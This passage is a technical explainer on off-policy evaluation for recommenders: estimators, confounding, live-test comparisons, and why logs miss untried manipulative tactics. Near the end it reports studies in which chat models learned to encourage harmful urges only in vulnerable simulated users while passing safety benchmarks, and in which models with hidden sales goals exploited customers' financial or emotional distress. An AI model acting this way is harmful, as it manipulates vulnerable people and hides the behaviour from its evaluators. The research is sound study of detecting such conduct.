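Suppose a news page has five sections, each filled uniformly at random from 20 stories, and a new policy always shows one particular story in each. IPS gives a weight of 20⁵ = 3.2 million to a logged page that matches the new policy's choices in all five sections, and zero to every other page. The additive estimator gives the full match a weight of 96. It also uses pages that match in only some sections, and about 23% of random pages match in at least one.

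Swaminathan and colleagues call this the pseudoinverse estimator, after the matrix operation in its general form. The data it needs to reach a given accuracy grows with the number of slots multiplied by the number of items, while the data IPS needs grows exponentially with the number of slots. On logs from a search engine, the pseudoinverse estimator did best at moderate data sizes, where IPS had high variance and a reward model had high bias. *Control Variates for Slate Off-Policy Evaluation* (Vlassis, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2021) reduced the error further under the same assumption.

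The additive estimator assumes that items do not interact. But two near-identical stories on one page are worth less than the sum of their separate values. An alarming headline may also make readers more likely to click on the advertisement below it. The estimator would spread that joint effect over the separate slots, which can make its estimate misleading when a new policy pairs the two more often. Weights also multiply when an evaluator follows one user over many visits.

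Some systems now build a list one item at a time, and each choice depends on the items already chosen. If the reward depends only on which items appear, the estimator needs the probability of choosing that set in any order. For the pair A and B, that is the probability of choosing A and then B plus the probability of choosing B and then A. A set of ten items has 3,628,800 possible orders, so adding up their probabilities quickly becomes impractical.

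*Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) computes the exact probability that a system picks a given set of items in any order. It works upward through subsets, calculating the probability of reaching each one from the probabilities of the subsets that are one item smaller. Ten items have only 1,024 subsets. The method requires that the system's next choice depend on which items it has already picked and not on their order. Models that read their own earlier picks in sequence don't meet this condition unless the operator always presents those picks in a fixed order, which changes the system itself. The amount of computation still doubles with each additional item, and Xie and colleagues prove that no exact method can avoid this in general. The method removes the variance that comes from treating different orders of the same set as different actions, but it does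 not help when the old system rarely showed the set at all.

### Systems that choose in two stages

Large recommenders usually have a candidate generator that cuts the catalogue down to a short list and a second policy that chooses from it. Changing the generator changes which items the second policy can show, so some of the newly available items may have had no chance of appearing in the log.

*Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) works out how each estimator errs when the new generator produces items the old one never did. IPS misses all the reward the new items would earn. The direct method includes the reward model's errors on both old and new items. The doubly robust estimator includes only the errors on new items, because the logged data correct the rest. To reduce the remaining error, the paper suggests either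 moving the new items' probability onto items that both generators produce, or grouping each new item with similar old ones and using those in its place. Both methods assume that new items would earn about as much as the old items chosen to represent them, which can't be checked from the log.

In *CASP*, Chapagain (2026) proposes choosing between candidate systems based on both their estimated value and the quality of the evidence. The method estimates each system's value with a doubly robust estimator, then subtracts a penalty proportional to the average squared weight. For the feed's new policy, the average squared weight is 2, so the 1,000 visits give an effective sample size of 500. The penalty therefore favours policies with larger effective sample sizes. Chapagain does not present the method as a way to find the highest-value policy. In simulations and a reconstruction from public film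 ratings, it chose better-supported policies when the highest estimates had weak support.

### When something hidden drove both the choice and the response

All of these methods can fail without warning if the evaluator uses the wrong propensities. Public datasets and older company logs often don't record propensities, so evaluators commonly estimate them by counting how often the system chose each item. This is safe only if the system's choices did not depend on the user. If the system used information that is missing from the log and that also affects the response, the result is hidden confounding.

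*Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) illustrates this with two items. One earns 0.7 on average from everyone. The other, a niche item, earns 1 from its fans and 0 from everyone else. The old system knows who the fans are and usually shows each person the better item, but the log does not record who is a fan.

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 visitors are fans of a niche item and that the system shows each visitor the item that is worse for them 10% of the time. It shows the niche item to 360 fans, who give a total reward of 360, and to 60 others, who give none. An evaluator who uses only the overall count estimates the propensity at 420/1,000 = 0.42. To evaluate a policy that shows everyone the niche item, IPS gives each of those 420 records a weight of 1/0.42 and estimates an average reward of 360/420 = 0.86. The item with general appeal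 scores 0.70, so the company would switch everyone to the niche item, although its true average reward would be 0.40.

The 360 fans who saw the niche item each had a 0.9 probability of being shown it, so each counts as 1/0.9, for a total of 400. The other 60 visitors who saw it each had a 0.1 probability, so each counts ten times, but their rewards are zero. With the system's actual propensities, the estimate is therefore 400/1,000 = 0.40, which is correct.

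Under these proportions, the ranking stays wrong unless the old system shows the worse item to more than about 22% of visitors. Jeunen and London simulated two million records for various settings, and counting-based IPS picked the wrong item unless the old system chose almost at random. A reward model fitted without knowing who the fans are makes the same mistake, because it is fitted to the same 360 rewards in 420 showings for the niche item. Self-normalising doesn't help either.

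The remedy is to have the system record the propensity when it makes the choice. That number reflects all the information the system used, even if the log doesn't store that information. The recorded propensity does not account for decisions made outside the system, such as when an editor overrides the algorithm because of breaking news that also changes what readers click on.

### Routine checks

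Before trusting an estimate, evaluators commonly run three checks on the log and the weights.

- **Do the weights average about 1?** For the feed they do: (800 × 0.5 + 200 × 3)/1,000 = 1. If the log had lost one in ten of B's showings, the average would fall to 0.96. In 1,000 visits it varies by about 0.03 through chance alone, so the check needs a longer log to detect a fault of this size. An average well below 1 can also mean that the new policy often chooses actions the old one never did. The check does not involve the rewards, so it cannot reveal missing clicks.
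- **How large is the effective sample size?** Chapagain recommends reporting it together with the largest weight and the share of the target policy's choices that have no support in the log.
- **Does the method reproduce a result that is already known?** The evaluator uses the log to estimate the value of a policy that has also run live, and compares the two. The ZOZOTOWN data allow this, because the log of each of the site's two systems can be used to predict the other's click rate.

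Jeunen and London prove that propensities estimated by counting always pass the first check, whatever the evaluator has overlooked. In the example, the 420 records each have a weight of 1/0.42, so the average weight over 1,000 visits is exactly 1. The effective sample size is also misleading, because it is 420 with the wrong propensities and about 155 with the right ones, which makes the faulty analysis appear to have more evidence.

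Only a comparison with a live result would expose the error, since the estimate would be 0.86 and the measured value 0.40. The comparison needs a policy that differs enough from the old system to test the weights. Re-estimating the old policy would not test them, because every weight would be 1 and the estimate would be the average of the logged outcomes.

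## How closely have log-based estimates matched live tests?

Some faults in a log-based estimate, such as propensities that leave out something the old system used, show up only when someone runs the policy live. Researchers have estimated a policy's value from another policy's log and compared the estimate with live results, using data from Yahoo, the advertising companies Criteo and CyberAgent, and the fashion site ZOZOTOWN. An estimate can be close to a policy's click rate and still be useless for deciding whether the policy beats the old one, because a typical update improves the click rate by only a small fraction.

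### Estimating a click rate

The closest match comes from Yahoo's front page, where Li and colleagues had a large random log and only about 20 stories to choose from. They used the random identifier stored in each browser to divide visitors into groups. One group saw stories picked uniformly at random, and another saw whichever story an existing algorithm rated most likely to be clicked, updated every five minutes. They replayed this sequence of top stories over the random group's log for the same ten days in November 2009. The estimated and live click rates were very close on every day, and also for individual stories with more than 20,000 live views. The error shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of events kept in the replay, as the theory predicts.

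Li and colleagues had more trouble with models that kept learning. Yahoo sometimes forced a story onto the page for a set period, and the log did not record when, so the live click rates were not directly comparable with the estimates. Instead, they divided the replay estimate by the live rate for each model and checked whether the ratio was the same for different models on the same day. If it was, replay would at least rank the models correctly.

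Li and colleagues compared a model that showed everyone the most popular story with one that chose the most popular story within each of 18 age and gender groups. Over 16 days in May 2009, with about 2 million views per group per day, the ratios between replay estimates and live click rates rose and fell together for the two models, with a fitted slope of 1.019. Over 18 days in 2010, they compared the first model with one that predicted clicks from each reader's features, and the slope was 1.113. They conclude that replay compares models reliably, and the 2009 result supports this well. The 2010 slope suggests that replay may have favoured one model over the other by about a tenth, which could reverse the ranking of two models only a few per cent apart.

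In the ZOZOTOWN data, the accuracy of the estimates depended on the size of the log. Saito and colleagues used the log of the site's adaptive system to predict the click rate of its random system, which was 0.35% live in the campaign covering all items. With 300,000 records, the typical error of IPS was about 14% of the live rate. A live test of the random system with 300,000 displays would have given an error of about 3%. With 10,000 records, the error of IPS was 54%, larger than the difference between the two systems' click rates.

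The most accurate estimator was a doubly robust one that shrinks large weights, with a typical error of about 9% on 300,000 records. But an evaluator without live results could not have known to choose it. In the men's and women's campaigns, it did best with 300,000 records, but the direct method did best with 10,000, although the direct method's error was still more than half the live rate. The shrinking estimator also has to be tuned for how strongly to shrink. In the campaign covering all items, an automatic procedure picked a setting that gave about a third more error than the best one tested.

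The errors in the CyberAgent comparison were much larger. CyberAgent used two algorithms to choose among about 55 designs for adverts in a mobile game, and only one algorithm took account of the user's characteristics. For seven days, CyberAgent randomly assigned each display in four advertising campaigns to one of the two algorithms. Narita and colleagues predicted the click rate of the algorithm that used these characteristics, which had 299,342 displays, from 40.1 million displays by the other algorithm. They made a separate prediction for each campaign in each of the 28 periods, because the algorithms updated every six hours.

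The typical error was about 73% of the live click rate with IPS, between 65% and 67% with two common versions of the doubly robust estimator, and about 56% with the version that Narita and colleagues propose. Their version fits a reward model on each half of the data and applies it to the other half, so it never uses a record to predict that record's own reward.

Part of that error probably comes from noise in the live figures, which were based on only about 2,700 displays per campaign and period. If one display in 200 led to a click, that would be about 13 clicks, and chance alone would shift the measured rate by about a quarter. The comparison is therefore more useful for ranking the estimators than for measuring how accurate each one is.

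Narita and colleagues got almost the same result whether they used the true propensities or estimated them by counting, as expected when the logging algorithm ignores the user. They also estimated from the log that choosing the best design for each type of user would raise the click rate by 30% in one campaign, but no one measured that gain live.

### Predicting the gain from a change

Gilotte and colleagues used 39 past A/B tests at Criteo, covering a few hundred billion recommendations. For each test, they estimated the new system's gain on a click-based measure using only the log from users who had the old system, then compared that estimate with the gain in the live test. They capped the weights at 100 and left out the uncapped estimators, whose confidence intervals would have been too wide to support any decision.

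| Estimator (all with capped weights) | Correlation with live gain | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped IPS | −0.15 (± 0.35) | 28% | 64% |
| Self-normalised over the whole log | 0.24 (± 0.18) | 47% | 33% |
| Self-normalised within groups of contexts | 0.36 (± 0.22) | 53% | 28% |
| Normalised for each context | 0.49 (± 0.13) | 56% | 16% |

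Clipped IPS predicted the live results poorly because clipping always lowered the estimate of the new system. Most of the decisive live results were improvements, and clipped IPS missed nearly two-thirds of them. Self-normalising over the whole log helped, but it can still get the direction of a change wrong.

Gilotte and colleagues illustrate this with a shop where 10% of customers are registered and worth 10 each on average, while the rest are worth 1. A new system raises the value of registered customers to 12, so the overall average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. Suppose clipping removes 30% of the weight from registered customers and none from the others. The self-normalised estimate is then 1.8, so the company rejects a real improvement. Normalising the two groups separately gives 2.1. Gilotte and colleagues found changes of this kind in several of their A/B tests.

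Even the best estimator predicted live gains only roughly. Its correlation of 0.49 means that its estimates account for about a quarter of the variation in the live gains, although noise in those gains would lower the correlation for any estimator. Of the changes the estimator predicted would be improvements, 44% turned out neutral or worse.

Gilotte and colleagues regard missed improvements as the more serious error, because nobody will ever test them live, whereas an A/B test will catch a policy wrongly predicted to be better. This makes sense when the live test is cheap and harmless. If the new system might manipulate people, however, a live test exposes them to the risk that using logs was supposed to avoid. Relying on the estimator would have led to live tests of many policies that did not improve on the old system.

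### Scores that ignore propensities

Many published comparisons of recommenders use a different kind of offline evaluation. The researcher hides an item from each user's history and measures how often each model predicts it. These accuracy scores are not weighted by propensity and don't require a record of what the old system showed.

Jeunen, Rohde and Vasile (2019) explain in *On the Value of Bandit Feedback for Offline Recommender System Evaluation* that unweighted accuracy scores measure how well a model predicts what a user will do anyway, rather than whether a recommendation will get the user to act, which is what matters in a live system. They note that these scores often correlate poorly with live performance, citing evidence that includes a 2014 evaluation of news recommenders on swissinfo.ch by Garcin and colleagues and a 2016 comparison of offline and online results by Rossetti,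 Stella and Zanker. These studies don't show that propensity-weighted estimates fail in the same way.

Jeunen and colleagues compared two log-based methods with a simulated A/B test, using a simulated shop with 2,000 items and six recommenders. Ranking the recommenders by accuracy on hidden items gave a very different order from the A/B test. Clipped IPS, using about 390,000 logged recommendations, gave wide confidence intervals that almost always contained the true click rate, and ranking the recommenders by the upper ends of those intervals gave the correct order. The exception was a recommender that chose items at random. Clipped IPS failed to predict its click rate because the log had too few relevant records. The simulated items never changed and the simulated users followed a program, so the study shows only that the weighting can work when its assumptions hold.

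### When a log picks the better policy more often than an A/B test

Researchers usually judge offline estimates against live tests. But when two policies are similar, comparing them on logged data is sometimes a more reliable way to identify the better one than running an A/B test of the same size.

Suppose the feed raises sensational video B's share from 20% to 30% of visits. If users respond as before, the click rate rises from 0.112 to 0.123. An A/B test with 1,000 visits in each group measures each click rate separately, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.014, which is larger than the 0.011 gain. The old policy would therefore show the higher click rate in about 22% of such tests.

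The company could instead use the old feed's log of 1,000 visits. The IPS estimate of the new click rate is slightly less precise than a live measurement, with a standard error of 0.0114 instead of 0.0104. But the standard error of the difference between the two policies is only 0.0033, and the company would pick the worse policy less than 0.1% of the time using the log.

This happens because both estimates come from the same visitors. If the log happens to contain unusually many people who click on everything, both estimates rise and most of the excess cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For the estimated values of two policies, A and B, the variance of the difference is

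Var(V̂_A − V̂_B) = Var(V̂_A) + Var(V̂_B) − 2 Cov(V̂_A, V̂_B).

Estimates of two similar policies from the same log usually have positive covariance, which reduces the variance of their difference. In an A/B test the covariance is zero because the two groups consist of different visits.

*A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) reports 10,000 simulated trials comparing two policies. The policies scored 0.80 on the paper's similarity scale, where 1 means identical. Comparing the average rewards of the two A/B groups picked the worse policy in 27.49% of trials. IPS on one policy's log did so in only 9.05%, even though its estimates of individual policies were less precise. Most of the A/B test's mistakes came from overestimating the worse policy and underestimating the better one in the same trial, which happened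 in 20.26% of trials with the A/B test but only 3.39% with IPS.

The advantage depends on how different the policies are. The table gives the standard error of the estimated difference for three changes to the feed, assuming 1,000 visits in the log and in each A/B group.

| Change in B's share of visits | True gain | A/B test, comparing averages | Log alone, with IPS | A/B test, with the middle-policy method |
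|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 20% to 60% | 0.044 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| 1% to 60% | 0.065 | 0.015 | 0.084 | 0.011 |

When B's share rises from 20% to 60%, the log-based estimate is only slightly more precise than the A/B test. If the old feed showed B on 1% of visits, the log-based estimate is almost six times less precise, because each click on B has a weight of 60.

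The last column uses a method that Konishi and colleagues propose for analysing A/B tests. They imagine a middle policy between the two being tested. They use each group's data to estimate the difference between that group's policy and the middle one, then add the two differences together. With the best choice of middle policy, each reward from either group has the weight

(π_A(a|x) − π_B(a|x)) / (π_A(a|x) + π_B(a|x)),

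which always lies between −1 and 1, so no record can dominate the result. In their experiments at a similarity of 0.5, this method reached a 5% error rate with 100 to 200 samples, whereas comparing averages needed 350 to 400. It still requires running both policies on people, but on fewer of them.

Konishi and colleagues' result holds only when IPS is valid and the policies are similar enough to keep the weights small. Criteo's estimates also subtracted two figures from the same log, but the weights on its ranked lists were too large for this to make the estimates precise.

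The A/B tests in this study were also simulated. Konishi and colleagues used KuaiRec, a dataset from the video app Kuaishou that records how much of each video a user watched for essentially every pairing of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos. They built the policies from these records and added random noise to the watch data. The simulated users responded to a video the same way whichever policy showed it, so the study leaves out any change in behaviour that a policy causes.

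### What outcomes and changes these comparisons cover

All the live comparisons used clicks or a measure based on clicks. None measured users' opinions of the items, changes in their preferences, or harm, so they provide no direct evidence on whether logs can be used to predict manipulation.

The test periods were also short. The Yahoo comparisons lasted 10, 16 and 18 days, and the ZOZOTOWN and CyberAgent ones lasted seven. Gilotte and colleagues say that A/B tests usually run for several weeks, but they don't give the lengths of the 39 they used. In every case, the log came from the same period as the live result, so the researchers were estimating how well another policy performed during that period, which is easier than predicting how well it will perform next month.

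The comparisons differed more in the size of the policy change than in their outcomes. The change was large at Yahoo, where the log came from a system that chose stories at random and the policy being evaluated showed one top story. Replay still gave good estimates because the random system regularly showed all of the 20 or so available stories. The ZOZOTOWN systems shared a catalogue of at most 80 items, and the CyberAgent ones shared about 55 designs. Criteo's changes were updates to a working recommender, but with ranked lists even a small update can produce very large weights. None of the comparisons tested a new kind of message missing from the log.

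The design of the ZOZOTOWN and CyberAgent live tests also limits what the comparisons can show about preference shift. Both companies assigned a policy at random for each display, not for each person, so the same user could see choices from both policies. If one policy had changed what users liked, that change would also have affected the clicks recorded for the other. The live result would then have contained much the same effect as the log, so a close match between them would not have ruled out a preference shift.

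Yahoo's design was better suited to detecting a change in readers' clicking habits, because each browser stayed in the same group unless its identifier changed. If the top-story policy had steadily made its readers more or less likely to click, its live click rate would have drifted away from the estimate based on the random group. The two stayed close on each of the ten days, which is weak evidence that clicking habits did not change much in that time. However, the test covered only news stories that human editors had selected, and Li and colleagues had counted consecutive views of a story by the same person as one visit.

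## What can a log say about a tactic the old system never used?

None of those live comparisons involved a new kind of message, which an evaluator worried about manipulation most needs to study. Suppose that message C, which the feed has never shown, makes visitors feel guilty by telling them that the people who made the videos are counting on them to watch. If the feed showed it, 40% of visitors would click, twice the rate for sensational video B, but nobody at the company knows this.

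The company is considering a policy that shows A on 20% of visits, B on 30% and C on 50%. If visitors respond to A and B as before, the policy's value is

0.2 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.278,

about two and a half times the old policy's 0.112. In the log of 1,000 visits, the importance weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for A and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for B, so IPS gives

(72 × 0.25 + 40 × 1.5) / 1,000 = 0.078.

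By this estimate the new policy is worse than the old one, and the company would conclude that guilt puts visitors off.

### An error that more data does not shrink

An action is unsupported in a given context if the logging policy had no chance of choosing it there. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that unsupported actions give IPS an average error of

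bias = −E[ Σ π(a|x) × r(x, a) ], summing over the actions a that are unsupported in context x.

IPS leaves out all the reward that the new policy would earn from actions the old one could not choose. For the feed, that is 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20, the gap between 0.278 and 0.078. This bias does not depend on the number of records. With a million visits, IPS would have a standard error of about 0.0003, so its confidence interval would be very narrow but centered near 0.078 instead of the true value of 0.278.

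The IPS estimate would be correct if nobody clicked on C, but it falls further below the true value as the guilt tactic becomes more effective.

When the log records a harm instead of a success, the error makes the new policy look safer than it is. Suppose the company scores each complaint as −1 and a visit without one as 0. IPS still gives C a total of zero, which is now the best possible score. If one in ten people who saw C would complain, the estimate would miss five complaints in every 100 visits. When Sachdeva and colleagues trained policies on simulated logs, shifting the same rewards from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0 made the policies that IPS selected much worse.

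They measure the size of the gap with the support divergence, the share of the new policy's choices that are unsupported:

D(π|π₀) = E[ Σ π(a|x) ], with the same sum over unsupported actions.

The support divergence for the feed is 0.5. Sachdeva and colleagues also prove a worst-case result for a company that uses IPS to pick the best of several candidate policies. Even with unlimited data, its pick may fall short of the best by the full range of the reward times the largest support divergence among the candidates. If clicks are scored 0 or 1, one candidate like the one with C is enough to make the possible loss 0.5 clicks per visit.

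The average weight shows how much of the new policy the log cannot cover. In each context, the expected weight is the sum of π₀(a|x) × π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) over the supported actions, which is the share of the new policy's choices that the old one could have made. The expected average weight and the support divergence therefore always add up to 1. The feed's weights average (800 × 0.25 + 200 × 1.5)/1,000 = 0.5, so the old policy could not have made half of the new policy's choices. This check needs only the logged propensities, so it is useful when a catalogue is too large for anyone to list the unsupported items.

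Self-normalising hides the warning because it divides by the total weight. The result is 78/500 = 0.156, which is believable and higher than the old policy's value, but only a little over half the true value.

### What the remedies put in place of the missing clicks

The log provides everything needed to calculate the new policy's value except tactic C's click rate. If that rate is c, the value is 0.078 + 0.5c. Every remedy is a way of choosing a value, or a range of values, for c.

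| Method | Click rate it implies for C | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IPS | 0 | 0.078 |
| Leaving C out and rescaling | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Reward model that predicts the same rate for C as for B | 0.20 | 0.178 |
| Worst-case bounds | 0 to 1 | 0.078 to 0.578 |
| Bounds that place C within 0.1 of B | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.128 to 0.228 |
| True value | 0.40 | 0.278 |

Leaving C out means setting its probability to zero and scaling up the others, so the new policy shows A on 40% of visits and B on 60%. The log covers both videos, so the estimate of 0.156 is unbiased, but it describes a policy that never shows C. Leaving C out has some merit as a deployment rule, since a company that shows only what its log covers will not release an untested tactic. But the company does not learn whether the tactic manipulates people. Sachdeva and colleagues also found that this rule produced poor policies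 in their experiments, probably because it often ruled out the best actions.

They prefer to cap the support divergence. With a cap of 0.05, IPS could underestimate a click rate by at most 0.05. In tests, this approach and the doubly robust estimator did well on image-classification and credit-card data converted into logs. But the tests measured how good the resulting policies were, and a cap adds no information about the unsupported actions. Under that cap, the feed could still show C to one visitor in 20. Chapagain's penalty for poorly supported policies does not solve this problem either, because Chapagain proves its guarantees only for policies that always choose actions the old system could also have chosen.

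A reward model can fill the gap by predicting the click rate for C. The error in the estimate is then the model's error on C multiplied by how often the policy shows C. If the model predicts 0.20 when the true rate is 0.40, and the policy shows C half the time, the estimate is too low by 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. To get C right, a model trained on videos with click rates of 0.09 and 0.20 would have to extrapolate to twice the higher rate. The doubly robust estimator has the same error, because it corrects the model with logged responses and there are none for C. When Sachdeva and colleagues gave the model fewer features, every method that relied on it got substantially worse, and they point out that these methods have no safeguard against a bad model.

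To tune their own method, they use the average reward of the actions the old system chose least often as the estimate for untried actions. In the feed, the least-chosen action is B, so the result would again be 0.178. This works if untried actions resemble rarely tried ones, but a company may have avoided a tactic for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

Data about one action can inform an estimate for another only through an assumption that connects them. The reward model in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) has separate parameters for each action, so even a billion showings of A and B would not narrow the range of estimates for C.

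### How wide the honest answer is

An evaluator who doesn't want to guess how the unused tactic would perform can report a range. The simplest range uses only the fact that a click rate lies between 0 and 1, which puts the new policy's value between 0.078 and 0.578. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) uses such worst-case bounds, usually called Manski bounds, as the starting point for its method. Apart from sampling error, the bounds always contain the true value. Their width is the support divergence multiplied by the range of the reward, so a longer log does not make them narrower.

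Even this range can be useful for a commercial decision. The new policy beats the old one if 0.078 + 0.5c is more than 0.112, which requires C's click rate to be above 0.068. Since even the plain video gets 0.09, the company might be willing to assume that C's rate is high enough. But the new policy would beat the old one whether C's click rate were 0.07 or 0.40, and someone worried about manipulation needs to know which it is.

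Khan and colleagues get narrower bounds by assuming that similar people respond similarly to the same action. Suppose a feed showed B only to visitors aged 30 and over, and 30-year-olds clicked 20% of the time. If the click rate changes by at most one percentage point per year of age, 25-year-olds must click between 15% and 25% of the time. The method uses the observed people to find the tightest limits for each person the old system would not have shown the action, then averages those limits. Khan and colleagues prove that with enough data these are the narrowest bounds the assumption allows.

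One test of the bounds used a public dataset about yeast, converted into a log by removing every action with a probability below 0.05. Under the strictest smoothness assumption tested, the bounds contained the true value in 41% of trials with 1,000 records and in none with 3,000 or more. The extra data showed that responses changed faster than the assumption allowed, and in that case the method returns no bounds. Under the loosest assumption, the bounds contained the true value in 71% of trials with 1,000 records and 98% with 10,000. But under that assumption, two cases could have expected outcomes of 0 and 1 even if they differed by only 0.2 on a single measurement scaled from 0 to 1.

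This kind of smoothness cannot help with C. It extends what happened when some people saw an action to other people who did not see it, and nobody saw C. An evaluator would need an assumption about how different actions compare, which Khan and colleagues say Higbee (2022) and Manski (2023) used in earlier work. Suppose the company's analysts assume that C's click rate is within 0.1 of B's, since both play on emotion. The bounds become

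0.078 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.128 and 0.078 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.228.

This range is narrow and lies entirely above the old policy's value, but it does not include the true value of 0.278. Allowing a difference of 0.2 would widen it to between 0.078 and 0.278, which only just reaches the true value. A and B differ by 0.11 in the log, which hints that 0.1 is too strict. But the log cannot refute the assumption, because it contains no showings of C. In the yeast experiment, by contrast, the data could contradict an assumption that was too strong.

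We can learn more from a log if the old system used the tactic on at least some people. Many systems follow fixed rules, such as sending a coupon only to customers whose predicted response exceeds a threshold. In *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023) compare customers just above and just below such a threshold, who are nearly alike except that only those above it got the coupon. They applied the method to data from Mercari, an online marketplace, and predicted that sending coupons to more customers would bring in more revenue than it cost.

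If the feed had sent C only to visitors who had been away for at least 30 days, the same method could compare people who had been away for 29 days with people who had been away for 31. Applying the result to everyone requires assuming that C affects all visitors equally, which is implausible for a message about guilt because it may affect a lapsed visitor differently from a daily one. Narita and colleagues note that if the assumption fails, their estimate still applies to people near the threshold, so it may be useful for evaluating small changes to the rule.

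### When the log records too little about the action

Support can also look complete when it is not, because a log usually identifies an action by an item number, and OPE treats every showing with the same number as the same action. Suppose the new policy never uses C but adds a guilt-inducing caption to B. The log supports both A and B, the average weight is 1, and IPS again gives 0.156 for a policy that shows A on 40% of visits and B on 60%. If the caption raises B's click rate to 0.40, the true value is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.276. None of the routine checks would detect the error, because B has the same number with or without the caption.

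A reminder's timing can matter as much as its wording. The same reminder may work quite differently at midday than at two in the morning, just after someone has closed the app.

How a video comes to be shown can affect how much of it people watch. In *When Category Means Move*, an audit of KuaiRand, the public dataset from the video app Kuaishou, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared normal and random showings for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. The average watch ratio, a capped measure of how much of a video someone watched, was 0.336 in normal operation and 0.133 when the app inserted videos at random. They attribute about 73% of the gap between category averages to differences in how people watched the same videos, and the rest to differences in how often each video appeared.

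Much of this probably reflects good matching, since the normal system picks videos that a user is likely to enjoy. The video's place in the list and the videos around it may matter too. The dataset does not include the video's position, the video it replaced or the probability of an insertion, so nobody can separate these explanations using the log alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore present their breakdown as descriptive, not causal.

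A coarse log of chatbot replies can leave out manipulation. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline customer who can take either a $150 voucher or a $420 refund and mentions that money is extremely tight. Without further instructions, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When it had hidden instructions to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. An evaluator could not tell this reply from one that argued for the voucher on its merits if the log stored only "recommended voucher".

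Treating every wording as a separate action is too fine a division, because a chat model seldom writes the same reply twice. A compromise is to store the text and label each reply by its tactic. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish replies that exploit a customer's situation from other sales talk. The best type of classifier was right 79% of the time when given only the reply, compared with 50% for guessing. General-purpose language models averaged at most 62% on the same task.

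Even two human annotators agreed less on whether a reply exploited the customer's situation (0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether it pushed the option (0.90). The classifiers also did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data, so a company that labels tactics this way would be least able to recognise new ones.

### When the old system hardly ever used the tactic

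If the feed had shown C on one visit in 1,000, the support condition would hold and IPS would be unbiased, but no log of 1,000 visits would give an estimate near the true value of 0.278. Each click on C has a weight of 0.5/0.001 = 500, so it raises the estimate from such a log by 0.5. About two-thirds of these logs contain no click on C, and their estimates are close to 0.078, which leaves out C's contribution. The others give estimates of about 0.578 or more.

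The average weight is not a reliable warning either. In about 22% of these logs, exactly one visitor sees C and does not click. That visitor's weight of 500 raises the average to about 1, so the log passes the check even though the estimate stays near 0.078. The effective sample size would reveal the problem, because it would be only about 4.

### When the tactic works on only a few people

A tactic may affect only a small share of users and still do serious harm to them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chat models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge, such as an urge to use drugs. Most rewarded appropriate advice, but 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the urge. The background descriptions of these users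 implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, almost never gave harmful advice in this setting. After training, it encouraged the vulnerable users to act on their urges and treated everyone else appropriately. The targeting also emerged when the descriptions did not call these users gullible. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, learned harmful behaviour in the same kind of training.

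Standard benchmarks did not detect the harmful behaviour. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original on tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Williams and colleagues also mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, which improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour.

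These users were simulated, and a language model produced their ratings, so the experiment does not show how many real people would respond this way. Williams and colleagues say that a version with real users would be very costly and might be unethical. Jiang and colleagues later found similar targeting without any training on feedback. They tested 15 models on 540 everyday decisions and varied one sentence in the customer's message, for example by replacing "Money is extremely tight for me right now" with its opposite. When the business running the chatbot gave the models a hidden goal, 12 of the 15 used the customer's distress or lack of money to promote it.

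Nine open-source models were given hidden instructions that openly stated a sales goal. When customers mentioned financial strain, the rate of exploitative replies rose by 10.4 percentage points beyond the effect of the goal alone. When they mentioned emotional distress, the increase was 6.7 points. The models exploited customers who said they knew little about the subject slightly less than those who said they knew a lot. One recent model, GPT-6.1-sol, almost never pushed the hidden goal. The customer messages were written for the study, so these figures measure how often models try to exploit people, not how often they succeed.

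Now suppose that 2% of the feed's visitors are especially prone to guilt, and a new policy shows C to all of them. It shows the other 98% A and B in the 40:60 mix. The support divergence is 0.02, so IPS can underestimate the policy's overall click rate by at most 0.02, an error many companies would accept. The expected average weight is 0.98, but in a log of 1,000 visits the average varies by about 0.03 by chance, so checking it would not reveal the problem. The log still contains no information about how the new policy would affect 20 of every 1,000 visitors.

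Support has to hold in every context, so showing C to other people would not fix this. If the old feed had shown C to a random 1% of all visitors, a log of 1,000 visits would contain, on average, 0.2 showings to the vulnerable group, and collecting 100 would take about 500,000 visits. The log would also need to contain the signs the new policy uses to recognise these people. Without them, the evaluator could not calculate the policy's probability of choosing C for a given visitor or look at the vulnerable group separately.

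### Can the company design a better log?

An obvious reply is that a company can choose what its system logs. If the log lacks C, the feed can start to include it at random on a small share of visits. Research on logging design asks how to do this efficiently. Douglas and colleagues show that an evaluator who knows nothing about the future target policy or the rewards limits the worst-case error by choosing uniformly at random. If both are known, the best logging policy chooses each action in proportion to

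π(a|x) × √r(x, a).

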